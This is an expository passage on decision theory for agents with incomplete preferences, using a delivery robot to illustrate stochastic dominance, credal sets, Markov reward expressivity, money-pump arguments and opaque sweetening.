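The weak order ranks Y above X, the weak\* order ranks X above Y, and the strong order leaves them incomparable. Y offers a better chance of the best outcome, and X a better chance of avoiding the worst. Bob's ranking doesn't determine which matters more, and the weak and weak\* orders can rank the two only because each omits one of the two relevant sets. The strong order, which the researchers describe as conservative, is the only one of the three that adds nothing to Bob's stated preferences. The choice of order makes no difference for the delivery robot, because all three reject SSD and leave SSS, SDS and SDD.

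The planner then turns the problem into one with several numerical objectives:

1. It combines a model of the garden with the automaton, so that each state describes both the world and the robot's progress towards the goals.
2. For each set in the chosen order, it creates one objective, which is to maximize the probability of ending in that set.
3. It looks for a *Pareto-optimal* policy, one for which no other policy improves some objective without worsening another.

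Rahmani and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is undominated under the chosen order. They find such a policy by maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives.

The weights define a utility function in which each outcome's utility is the total weight of the sets that contain it. Under the weak order, weights of 0.466, 0.412 and 0.122 for the three sets give p₁ a utility of 1, p₂ 0.412, p₃ 0.122 and p₄ 0. How the planner fills in Bob's missing comparison therefore depends on the weights. By trying many weights, it can show him the policies that different answers would produce.

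The combined model had 36,649 states. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each order and found that no policy they computed dominated another. Under any policy, the chance of p₁ was below 25%, because achieving it takes all twelve time steps and any interruption rules it out. The chances of p₂ and p₃ varied widely. One policy gave p₃ a 74% chance and p₂ only 1%, while another gave p₂ 81% and p₃ 12%. Both are undominated, so Bob's ranking gives him no basis for choosing between them.

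In a second experiment, the robot moved in its intended direction only 70% of the time. With a reliable robot and equal weights, all three orders had produced the same probabilities: 24% for p₁, 5% for p₂, 70% for p₃ and 1% for p₄. With the unreliable robot, the planner mostly gave up on tulips:

| Order | Implied utility of p₂ and p₃ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/3 | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
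| Strong | 1/2 | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Weak\* | 2/3 | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

Rahmani and colleagues attribute the shift to the lower chance of reaching the tulips and then another flower in time. The differences between the orders can also be explained by the utilities that equal weights imply, shown in the second column on a scale where p₁ is worth 1 and p₄ is worth 0. The more p₂ is worth compared with p₁, the less reason the robot has to gamble on p₁. Equal weights therefore contain a judgement about risk that Bob never made, even though they may look neutral.

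In later work, *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) add a second player with opposite preferences. In their example, one drone tries to deliver three packages on a five-by-five grid while another tries to stop it. From some starting cells the second drone can prevent every delivery, while from others the first can guarantee one of its undominated outcomes.

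Games with several objectives are computationally hard, so one approach replaces the set of utility functions with a single number called a *rank*. Undominated outcomes have rank 0. Once those are removed, the outcomes that become undominated have rank 1, and so on. Each player minimizes the worst rank it might get. For the delivery robot, (0, 0) has rank 0, (10, 0) and (5, 1) have rank 1, (15, 0) and (5, 2) have rank 2, and (25, 0) has rank 3. A strictly better outcome always has a lower rank, but the ranks also order incomparable outcomes, such as (5, 2) and (25, 0).

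Minimizing the worst rank can give a dominated strategy, although the paper claims it never does. Suppose one of the robot's strategies can end in (5, 2) or (25, 0) and another can end in (5, 1) or (25, 0). Both have a worst rank of 3, yet the second dominates the first by the paper's definition. The proof that strategies minimizing each player's worst rank form an equilibrium has a similar gap. It assumes that an outcome's ranks for the two players always have the same sum, but the robot's outcome (25, 0) has ranks 3 and 0, while (5, 2) has ranks 2 and 0. The method may still work well for particular rankings, but these guarantees don't hold for every incomplete ranking.

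Two other papers use preference automata. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies them to finding equilibria, and *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses how a robot could learn such an automaton by asking a person to compare pairs of behaviours.

### Unknown probabilities

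All these comparisons use known probabilities, but the owner of the delivery robot may know only that crates and puddles are both fairly common. The owner can represent this with the set of all probability distributions they consider possible, often called a *credal set*. One table then beats another only if it does so under every distribution in the set. The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of choice of this kind in the 1980s.

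Not knowing a probability can rule out comparisons that would be possible if it were known. Among the robot's deterministic tables, SDS stochastically dominates SSD only if crates and puddles are exactly equally likely. If crates are more likely, SSD gives the robot the better chance of being at most five minutes late, and if puddles are more likely, SSD gives it the better chance of breaking nothing.

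The comparison is much more robust for an owner who judges tables by average minutes and average breakages. Switching from SSD to SDS adds ten minutes at crates and saves twenty at puddles, so the average delay falls unless crates are at least twice as likely as puddles. The switch also prevents two breakages at crates and causes one at puddles, so average breakages fall unless puddles are at least twice as likely as crates. To reject SSD, this owner needs to know only that neither obstacle is at least twice as likely as the other.

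Manski applies stochastic dominance to sets of distributions. In his example, a farmer can plant corn, plant soy, or leave a plot of land fallow. Planting either crop costs 1. The output of corn is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that of soy anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The farmer knows that corn will sell for between 2 and 4 and soy for between 2 and 3, but has no probabilities for these prices. Even at its lowest price, soy makes a profit between 0 and 1, so planting it dominates leaving the land fallow. Soy also dominates corn if corn sells at its lowest price, where its profit is between −1 and 1, but not if corn sells at its highest, where its profit is between −1 and 3. The farmer should therefore plant something, but dominance does not determine which crop.

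Manski considers either crop rational. He argues that decision makers want to do well in the choice they actually face and don't need to be consistent across choices they will never face. He thinks respecting dominance is the only requirement everyone should accept. He accepts maximizing expected utility as one way to choose among the undominated options, along with maximizing the worst result or the median result.

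This argument is persuasive for a farmer with a single decision, but a decision table is a plan for several situations, most of which won't arise on a given trip. Its designer therefore has to consider rows together, as SSD showed. That is compatible with Manski's principle if we treat the whole table as the actual choice. However, his position may give very little guidance, a problem discussed in a later section.

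### Undominated but never optimal

With a set of distributions, an option can survive every pairwise comparison without being the best choice under any of them. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, and an agent must choose between three acts with these utilities:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Let p be the probability of state 1, and suppose the agent knows nothing about it. The average utility is 10p for A, 4 for B and 10(1 − p) for C. Neither A nor C beats B under every distribution, because B is better than A when p is below 0.4 and better than C when p is above 0.6. B is therefore undominated. But B is never optimal, because for every p, either A or C has an average of at least 5.

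The statistician Peter Walley accepted options like B, and the philosopher Isaac Levi rejected them. Walley's rule, *maximality*, keeps every option that no other option beats under all the distributions. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that Aumann had already considered it in 1962. Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, keeps only options that are optimal under at least one distribution. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that maximality lets us defend an option with a different distribution against each rival, whereas E-admissibility requires one distribution that works against all of them. B needs a low p against A and a high p against C.

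The two rules disagree about B only if the agent is uncertain enough. If p lies between 0.45 and 0.55, A and C both average at least 4.5, so each beats B under every distribution and both rules reject B. The rules also never disagree when there are only two options.

The main argument for Levi's rule is that tossing a fair coin to choose between A and C has an expected utility of 5 in either state, which beats B's 4. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, makes this argument with a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. One of his options gives 2.35 however the coin lands, and is maximal but not E-admissible. Another gives 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third gives nothing on heads and 4 on tails. An agent who chooses between these last two at random, with an 80% chance of the first of them, can expect 2.4 in either case.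 Troffaes shows that no mixture can beat an E-admissible option in this way, and that the two rules coincide if the agent may randomize freely.

A defender of B could reply that an agent with a deterministic table can't toss the coin. Its only alternatives to B are A and C, and neither is better than B under every distribution. If the agent cares only about the worst expected utility, it would choose B from the three acts, with 4 against 0 for the others. Levi's rule still rejects B in this case, so a defender of the rule needs an argument that doesn't rely on the coin toss. It is a weaker reply that B guarantees 4 while the coin toss may end in 0, because the utilities should already reflect how bad the agent considers a poor result, and the coin toss has a worst expected utility of 5.

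Axioms haven't settled the choice between the rules. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identifies for each rule a set of conditions that exactly characterizes it, so anyone choosing between the rules can instead choose between the sets of conditions. Ease of computation might also influence the choice. Troffaes reports that, for n options, Levi's rule requires solving n linear programs, while Walley's requires up to n² − n comparisons, each involving a smaller linear program.

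SSD raises the same issue if the owner knows neither the relative chances of crates and puddles nor how to weigh minutes against breakages. The earlier coin-tossing table dominated SSD because it replaced as many straight runs at crates as detours at puddles, and matching those numbers requires knowing how common the two obstacles are. If the ratio is unknown, no single table, even a randomized one, stochastically dominates SSD under every distribution. Yet SSD is never optimal while both obstacles have some chance of appearing, because no utility function that respects the owner's strict preferences can support both of its open entries. No priority list could produce them for the same reason. Levi's test, applied to every combination of a distribution and such a utility function, therefore rejects SSD, while a dominance test keeps it.

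Randomizing doesn't make the two tests agree here because Troffaes's result assumes a single utility function. SSD could be optimal if an outcome's value depended on the state, for example if a broken item mattered more at a puddle than at the crates. *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that utilities of this kind appear when a theorist drops both completeness and the axiom that an outcome's value is the same in every state. The robot's owner counts only minutes and broken items, wherever the breakage happens, so this possibility gives the owner no reason to keep SSD.

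## Best policies over time without a reward function

So far the designer has compared whole tables before the robot has seen anything. An agent that acts several times must also choose partway through, when the plan that was best at the start may no longer be best. Most work on planning over time gives the agent a *reward*, a number for each step, and has it maximize the expected total. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) ask when a best policy exists given only a preference relation. Their interest comes from methods that train language models on people's comparisons, because existing guarantees for those methods assume that a reward function generated the comparisons.

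### The Direct Preference Process

Their model, the *Direct Preference Process*, has five parts:

- a finite set of percepts
- a finite set of actions
- a horizon T, the number of actions the agent takes
- an environment, which gives the probability of each possible next percept and may depend on the whole history
- a preference relation on lotteries over complete histories, those in which the agent has taken all T actions

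Policies in this model may randomize. Let D(π, h) be the lottery over complete histories that results from starting at history h and following policy π. Let D(π, h, a) be the lottery that results from taking action a at h and then following π.

A history is *attainable* if some policy reaches it with positive probability. A policy π is *optimal* if D(π, h) ≽ D(π′, h) for every attainable history h and every policy π′. An optimal policy must therefore be at least as good as every other policy, not merely undominated, even from histories that it would avoid.

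Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a language model talking to a user. The user's messages are the percepts, the model's messages are the actions, and the user's next message may depend on the entire conversation. In the formal model, every history contains a first percept, so to compare the delivery robot's tables before the camera returns anything, we can add a starting percept, "switched on", and a first action that does nothing.

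### Complete rankings with no optimal policy

A complete preorder does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose an agent acts once, by going straight or taking a detour. It prefers a higher probability of going straight to a lower one, except that it ranks going straight for certain last. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no policy is best because, as in the Number Choosing Game, any probability below 1 can be raised and still be below 1. An agent that cannot randomize does have a best policy, because it has only two tables and ranks the detour higher.

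Banning randomness does not always help. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' counterexample, an agent acts twice. It wants to take one particular action as often as possible if a given early history is certain to occur, and as rarely as possible otherwise. At the start, the history is uncertain because it depends on chance, so the best plan is never to take the action. Once the history has occurred, it is certain, so taking the action is better. No policy is best at both moments, even though the preference relation stays the same.

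Limits on averages can cause the same conflict. Suppose the robot's corridor is equally likely to be clear or to contain crates. Going straight past the crates breaks one item, and the detour adds ten minutes. The owner wants the least delay that keeps average breakage to at most half an item. When the robot is switched on, the best plan is to go straight either way, which breaks exactly half an item on average. Once the robot sees the crates, going straight is certain to break one item, which exceeds the limit, so the detour is better. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that goals with such constraints can violate the independence and continuity axioms.

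### Working backwards

The missing condition is *consistency*, which requires that if L ≽ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N for every lottery N and every p strictly between 0 and 1. This is half of the independence axiom, which also requires the converse. If the ranking is complete and consistent, mixing both lotteries with a third can turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The owner with the breakage limit violates consistency. This owner prefers (10, 0) to (0, 1), but the preference reverses when each is mixed evenly with (0, 0), because the second mixture is within the limit and has less delay.

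Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if the ranking of lotteries over attainable complete histories is a complete preorder that satisfies consistency, a deterministic optimal policy exists. A designer can find it by filling in the table backwards:

1. Take each history with one action left. Each action leads to a lottery over complete histories. Enter a best one.
2. Move to the histories with two actions left. The later entries are now fixed, so each action again leads to a single lottery. Enter a best one.
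3. Continue back to the first action.

To see why this works, suppose the table is best from every history one step after h. A rival policy at h leads to some mixture of those later histories. If we replace the rival's behaviour after each of them with the table's, consistency implies that the result is at least as good. The modified rival differs from the table only at h. The table's action there is at least as good as any other action and, by consistency again, any mixture of actions, so the table is also best from h.

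The same reasoning shows that a policy π is optimal if D(π, h) ≽ D(π, h, a) for every action a at every attainable history h with an action still to take. This test only requires checking single departures from π, after which the agent returns to π. If a reward function expresses the preferences, the test becomes the Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning with rewards. It sets the value of a history equal to the reward there plus the highest expected value any action can achieve afterwards.

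The *optimal action set* at a history contains every action that ties for best there, given that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The set is the same whichever optimal policy we use to calculate it. A deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from these sets. Colaço Carr and colleagues state this for randomizing policies too, but although a randomizing policy that always chooses from these sets is optimal, an optimal one may sometimes choose outside them. Suppose an owner cares only whether a delivery has some chance of being on time. Tossing a coin between an action that may succeed and one that can't still leaves some chance, so the coin toss is optimal even though one of the two actions isn't.

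### Unacceptable risk

Consistency is weak enough to allow preferences that no reward function can express. Let E be a set of complete histories that the owner considers unacceptable, such as those in which the robot injures someone. Let u be a utility function on complete histories, and let β be a negative number below every value of u. (The paper omits "negative", but with a positive β, more risk would raise the score.) Colaço Carr and colleagues score a lottery as follows:

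- If the probability of E is zero, the score is the average of u.
- If the probability of E is some q above zero, the score is βe^q, which falls as q rises.

Any lottery without risk therefore beats any lottery with risk. Among risky lotteries, only the probability of E matters.

This ranking is complete because every lottery has a score. It is also consistent. If L ≽ M, then L gives E no more probability than M does, and the same holds after we mix both with N. If M's mixture is risky, L's mixture is no riskier and so at least as good. If M's mixture is safe, then L, M and N are all safe, and the comparison depends only on averages, whose order mixing preserves.

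Suppose the robot makes two trips. On the first, a worker is standing in the corridor. Going straight causes no delay but has a 1% chance of injuring the worker, while the detour is safe and costs 20 minutes. On the second trip the corridor is clear, and a detour would waste 10 minutes. Working backwards, the designer starts with the second trip:

| First trip | Result of going straight | Result of a detour | Optimal actions |
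|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, nobody hurt | No delay | 10 minutes late | Straight |
| Straight, worker hurt | Injury | Injury | Both |
| Detour | 20 minutes late | 30 minutes late | Straight |

On the first trip, going straight now leads to a 1% chance of injury, and the detour is certain to cause a 20-minute delay. The detour is best.

Now suppose the first detour is blocked, so the 1% risk is unavoidable. At the start, going straight on the second trip and taking the detour are equally good, because both plans carry the same risk. No reward function can produce this tie, because it would have to assign a higher reward to the safe history without a delay than to the safe history with one, and that difference would have a weight of 99% in the average. The optimal policy still avoids the pointless detour, because it must also be best from the history in which nobody was hurt.

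A reward function may nevertheless lead to the same actions in a given environment. In the original example, the robot takes the first detour if the penalty for an injury is greater than that for 2,000 minutes of delay, since 1% of 2,000 is 20. If the chance of injury were 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed 20,000 minutes. No finite penalty is large enough for every positive chance of injury, but a designer who knows the chances can pick one that is large enough for them.

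The preference also has a practical drawback, because almost anything a real robot does has some tiny chance of injuring someone. If every plan is risky, this owner always prefers the less risky one and ignores delay, even when two plans are equally risky.

The paper's other example uses a second utility function only to break ties in the average of the first, like the earlier owner who looked at lateness only when average breakages were equal. These preferences violate continuity, and they too have optimal policies but no reward function.

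### Rankings with gaps

The proof that an optimal policy exists requires completeness, because the designer must find a best action at every step. The delivery robot's owner has no best action at the crates, and so no optimal policy. The one-step test is still valid for any consistent preorder, even an incomplete one, because its proof only replaces one lottery with another that is at least as good, which doesn't require every pair to be comparable.

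An owner whose ranking has gaps may therefore still have an optimal policy. For example, the earlier owner counts a broken item as between 8 and 15 minutes. If this owner considers one lottery at least as good as another when its average total in minutes is no higher at every rate in that range, then SDS passes the one-step test, because SDS is best at every such rate. It remains optimal over any number of trips if the robot's actions don't affect what it meets later.

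If some history has no best action, working backwards with undominated actions could produce SSD, which SDS dominates. A designer could avoid this by keeping every undominated lottery at each history, combining them at the step before and comparing again. Under stochastic dominance, which satisfies full independence, this method never discards part of an undominated policy that the agent might use, but the lists of lotteries can become long.

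Filling the gaps in the owner's preferences first, as a fixed priority list does, is easier. Working backwards with any complete, consistent ranking that agrees with all the owner's strict preferences gives an undominated policy, but that policy depends on comparisons the owner never made.

### Limited memory

Working backwards produces a separate entry for each history, but many agents can't remember their whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an agent's memory with a *feature map*, which assigns each history one of finitely many features. A feature might be the last three percepts and the actions between them. The agent must behave the same way at any two histories of equal length with the same feature. It may behave differently if their lengths differ, so in effect it always knows what time it is.

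For deterministic tables, an optimal policy that uses only the features exists if and only if, for each group of attainable histories that the agent cannot tell apart, some action is optimal at all of them. For instance, the robot with one bit of memory would need that bit if its only optimal action at a puddle were to detour after crates and to go straight otherwise. Here too, randomizing can create an exception. If the owner wants only some chance of punctuality, a coin toss between two actions may be optimal at both of two histories that the agent cannot tell apart, even if each requires a different action.

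This condition is hard to check, because the designer must first work out the optimal action sets. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore give two conditions that together guarantee an optimal feature-based policy:

1. The preferences depend only on how often each pair of a feature and an action occurs. The designer may give different times different weights, for example to make early steps count for more. The weighted frequencies form a probability distribution over the pairs, and the ranking of such distributions must be complete and consistent.
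2. Histories of equal length with the same feature lead to the same probabilities for the next percept after any given action. The feature, the action and the next percept also determine the next feature.

The first condition covers every goal given by a weighted sum of rewards for feature–action pairs, and some that no such sum can express. An owner's goal of minimizing average breakages first and average delay second meets this condition if the feature includes the current percept, because the percept and action determine what happens on each trip. The second condition is strong, as Colaço Carr and colleagues acknowledge, and fails if the agent has forgotten anything that helps predict the next percept.

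Both memory results assume completeness. If the ranking is incomplete but a deterministic optimal policy exists, the test with action sets still works for deterministic tables. Without completeness, the two conditions no longer guarantee that an optimal policy exists, but a designer can still use the frequencies of future pairs to check whether a proposed policy is optimal.

### What rewards can express

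Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can understand all goals as maximizing expected total reward. Whether this is true depends partly on what the reward can be a function of. If it can be a function of the whole history, a designer can turn any utility function on complete histories into a reward function by setting the reward to zero until the end and then to the history's utility. Preferences can be represented by a reward function of this kind exactly when they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

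Researchers usually work with *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step, typically the current state of the environment and the action. Such a reward can easily single out one decision table over states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that it can be +1 when the agent takes the action listed in the table and −1 otherwise. Problems arise when a designer wants to accept several tables or rank them.

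In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

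A version with the delivery robot shows why. On every trip it passes some crates and then a puddle, each on the left or the right. The owner wants it to keep to one side so that people can predict its path, but doesn't mind which side. Left–left and right–right are therefore acceptable, and left–right and right–left are not. Under a Markov reward, the robot receives a separate reward for passing each obstacle. The two acceptable policies have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair includes both ways of passing each obstacle. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Adding the side of the last pass to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on whether the robot has switched sides.

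Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient way to check whether a task has a Markov reward. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits them. The requirements are therefore linear, and a linear program can either find a suitable reward or show that there is none. In each experimental setting, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

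Their treatment of partial orderings differs from that of the Direct Preference Process. A reward only has to agree with the comparisons in the ordering, and it may rank the remaining pairs in any way. Gaps in the ordering therefore make a task easier to express, but the agent then pursues a completed version of the designer's ranking.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start instead from preferences among lotteries over histories that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They add *memorylessness*, which requires that a shared past never affects the ranking of two futures. The utility of a first step t followed by a history τ is then u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. Suppose driving through a puddle soaks the remaining parcels and halves the value of delivering them. Later plans keep their ranking, but the differences in utility between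 them are halved, so m = 1/2 for that step. They need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get the usual sum of rewards, where m = 1 throughout.

Bowling and colleagues don't require the environment to be Markov. Under their extra axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, putting the same step t before two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. They prove that preferences satisfy this and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms exactly when a Markov reward, with γ as its discount, expresses them. The preferences for the robot that should keep to one side violate the new axiom. The better side at the puddle is whichever side the robot took at the crates, so changing the earlier step reverses the preference. The axiom doesn't allow this, because multiplying a difference by a number that is never negative cannot reverse it.

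Both results assume completeness, so they don't identify a reward for a ranking with gaps. A designer can use several Markov rewards together instead of one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura shows that such rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies. Two are enough for the robot. The first pays 1 for passing the crates on the left and −1 for passing the puddle on the left, and the second reverses the signs. The robot keeps to one side exactly when neither total is negative. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power comes from giving up at least one of their axioms.

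Other ways of stating goals have their own limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't produce but reward machines and linear temporal logic can. A reward machine uses a finite automaton to keep track of the past, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing the order of events. In a deterministic environment, however, an LTL formula only sorts deterministic policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it can't put three policies in order.

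## Exploitation and indecision

When a ranking has gaps, an agent may often take either of two actions. Critics argue that this freedom lets other people exploit the agent through a series of offers. They also argue that a ranking with many gaps rules out too little to be useful.

### The money pump

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a fork. Road A leads to (4, 1), four minutes late with one item broken, and road B leads to (10, 0). Partway along road B, a side road leads to (5, 1). The owner strictly prefers (4, 1) to (5, 1) but cannot compare either with (10, 0). At the fork, the robot may take road B, because (10, 0) isn't worse than (4, 1). At the side road, it may turn off, because (5, 1) isn't worse than (10, 0). It then arrives a minute later than it would have by road A, with the same breakage.

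A *money pump* is a series of choices that each seem acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off than it needed to be. In many versions, a trader makes the offers and profits from the agent's loss. Philosophers often write A, A⁻ and B for options related like (4, 1), (5, 1) and (10, 0). *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2014) describes a money pump in which the agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to a slightly better B⁺, and swaps B⁺ for A. The agent then has A again but ten cents less, and the trader can repeat the offers.

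The pump works only if A and B are incomparable and B remains incomparable to A⁻, a slightly worse version of A. If A and B were equally good, A⁻ would be strictly worse than B, and the agent would refuse to swap B for A⁻.

The pump also depends on the agent's cooperation. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X must accept every swap around the cycle, even at a small price. Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend completeness and other axioms, calls such a pump *forcing*. The robot's pump is non-forcing because the owner's ranking permits each step but doesn't require it. In the repeating version, only the ten-cent upgrade is compulsory. After a trader gives the agent B in exchange for A, the agent may keep B.

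How much protection this gives depends on how the agent picks. If the robot tosses a fair coin at each junction, it ends up with (5, 1) a quarter of the time. In the repeating version, a trader who keeps making offers to a coin-tossing agent collects an average of ten cents for every five offers. A fixed priority list stops both pumps. If the robot takes road B because (10, 0) is above (4, 1) on the list, then (10, 0) is also above (5, 1), and the robot won't turn off.

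### Keeping what you hold

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* suggests another defence, in which the agent keeps what it already has when the ranking does not compare the two options. An agent with A then refuses to swap it for B. It accepts only strict improvements, and since these never form a cycle, no series of swaps can leave it with something worse than it had.

The robot at the fork is on neither road, so the designer has to choose a default, as with the committee described earlier. The policy can also miss gains. Suppose an agent holds A⁻ and knows that a trader will offer B for A⁻ and then A for B. Accepting both offers would leave the agent with A, which is better than A⁻, but it refuses B because B is no better than A⁻, so it is never offered A.

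Wentworth also considers preferences that depend on how the agent reached its current position. He imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. A modeller can handle this by splitting "New York" into two states, one for each route. A decision table can do the same by using separate rows for different histories.

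### Remembering what you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the agent's history in a different way. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he disputes the common claim that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. To avoid money pumps, he proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, a robot that has passed road A may stay on road B but may not turn off for (5, 1).

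This policy works best when the agent has some foresight. If the robot passes road A and then finds road B blocked beyond the side road, (5, 1) is the only outcome left, and the policy forbids it. The policy also lets the agent that starts with A⁻ refuse B and so miss the improvement to A.

An agent can address both problems by choosing a whole plan in advance, as far as it can foresee its options. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a rule of this kind, in which the agent compares all the plans still available to it and picks from the acceptable ones. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A rule of keeping what you hold makes an agent unexploitable but not opportunistic.

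For the robot, a plan is a table over histories. Suppose that on some mornings road A is closed and the robot has to take road B. One possible table is:

| Percepts so far | Action |
|---|---|
| Fork, road A open | Take road B |
| Fork, road A closed | Take road B |
| Fork, road A open; then side road | Stay on road B |
| Fork, road A closed; then side road | Turn off |

In the third row, the robot refuses (5, 1) because it could have had (4, 1), but in the fourth it accepts (5, 1) because (4, 1) was never available. The robot faces the same two roads in both rows, so it has to remember whether road A was open.

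### Should the past matter?

Gustafsson objects to this dependence on the past. In his view, a choice should depend only on the options that remain. His argument, applied to the robot, goes as follows:

1. Taking road B and then turning off is irrational, because the robot knowingly ends up with (5, 1) when it could have had (4, 1).
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
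3. Turning off is not irrational, because (5, 1) is no worse than (10, 0), the only other outcome still available.
4. The mistake must therefore be taking road B at the fork.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later. Taking road B is therefore irrational even if the robot goes on to stay on it.

The conclusion is that the robot must take road A whenever it is open. An agent that follows this rule avoids the money pump without filling the gaps in its preferences, but Gustafsson uses the rule as a premise in another money-pump argument for completeness.

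A defender of the table might say that the robot should stay on road B when it reaches the side road, because it should assume its earlier choice was rational, and passing road A was rational only if it was going to stay on road B. Gustafsson replies that this is the sunk-cost fallacy. Road A is no longer available, and regret about passing it doesn't make (10, 0) any better than (5, 1).

The reply is stronger against a person who deliberates again at each junction than against a robot with a fixed table. If the designer has written "stay on road B" in the relevant row, the robot will stay. Gustafsson's rule would still forbid the robot to take road B at the fork, even though it is certain never to leave that road. Thornley argues that the important question for artificial agents is whether they can make a plan and stick to it, whether or not philosophers consider that rational. Francis and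 Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

### Would the agent gain by filling the gaps?

The table above avoids the pump every morning, but the designer could still do better. Suppose road A is open half the time. The table produces (10, 0) when road A is open and (5, 1) when it is closed. If the robot instead took road A when it was open and stayed on road B when it was closed, it would get (4, 1) and (10, 0) half the time each. This lottery stochastically dominates the first, because it has the same chance of (10, 0) and replaces (5, 1) with (4, 1). The designer has made the same kind of mistake as with SSD in the earlier example, by choosing entries that are defensible individually but dominated in combination.

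*Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, relies on a gain of this kind. In that paper, the pizza committee described earlier reached a complete ranking by bargaining. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if one option is strictly better than another and a third is incomparable with both. They argue that an agent with such preferences has an incentive to commit to a more complete ranking. Unless road A is open exactly half the time, the robot can do so by randomizing, as the committee did. If the gaps exist because several people disagree, an outsider could even charge a fee for arranging the change.

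Petersen replies that an agent using his rule cannot predictably do better by its own standards through some other series of actions, so it has no such incentive. The robot illustrates the reply. A designer who compares whole tables under stochastic dominance rejects the table above from the start, without adding anything to the owner's ranking. Three patterns of behaviour remain when road A is open half the time:

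| Road A open | Road A closed | A complete ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (10, 0) | (4, 1), then (10, 0), then (5, 1) |
| (4, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 1), then (5, 1), then (10, 0) |
| (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0), then (4, 1), then (5, 1) |

The robot acts as if it had a complete ranking, whichever one the designer installs. People in this debate call this effect *trammelling*, and some think Petersen's rule only makes it happen earlier, when the agent chooses its plan.

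That is a fair description of the robot's behaviour, but the owner's preferences still have gaps. Suppose the robot follows the first pattern and somebody offers to open road A on a closed morning for a fee. An owner who had completed the ranking in the way shown would have a reason to pay a small enough fee. The actual owner has no such reason, because (4, 1) is not better than (10, 0). Wentworth and Lorell have shown that incomplete preferences can leave an agent worse off when it applies them one choice at a time. It doesn't follow that an agent comparing whole plans has to complete its preferences.

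### Opaque sweetening

The comparison of whole tables relies on stochastic dominance, which some philosophers reject for incomplete preferences. Their main test case comes from Caspar Hare. In it, you cannot compare prizes A and B, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. Somebody tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the right box. You know about the dollar but can't see the prizes. Must you take the right box?

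| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take right | A + $1 | B + $1 |
| Take left | B | A |

The case for taking the right box is that both boxes offer the same chances of A and B, but only the right one includes a dollar. Stochastic dominance therefore favours it. So does *prospectism*, Hare's theory that an action is permissible exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some way of completing the agent's preferences. The right box has the higher expected utility however you complete the agent's preferences between A and B.

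The case for permitting either box is that you would have no preference if you could see inside. Whichever way the coin landed, you would be choosing between one prize and the other prize plus a dollar. If you already know that you would have no preference after looking, it seems odd that you must take the right box before looking.

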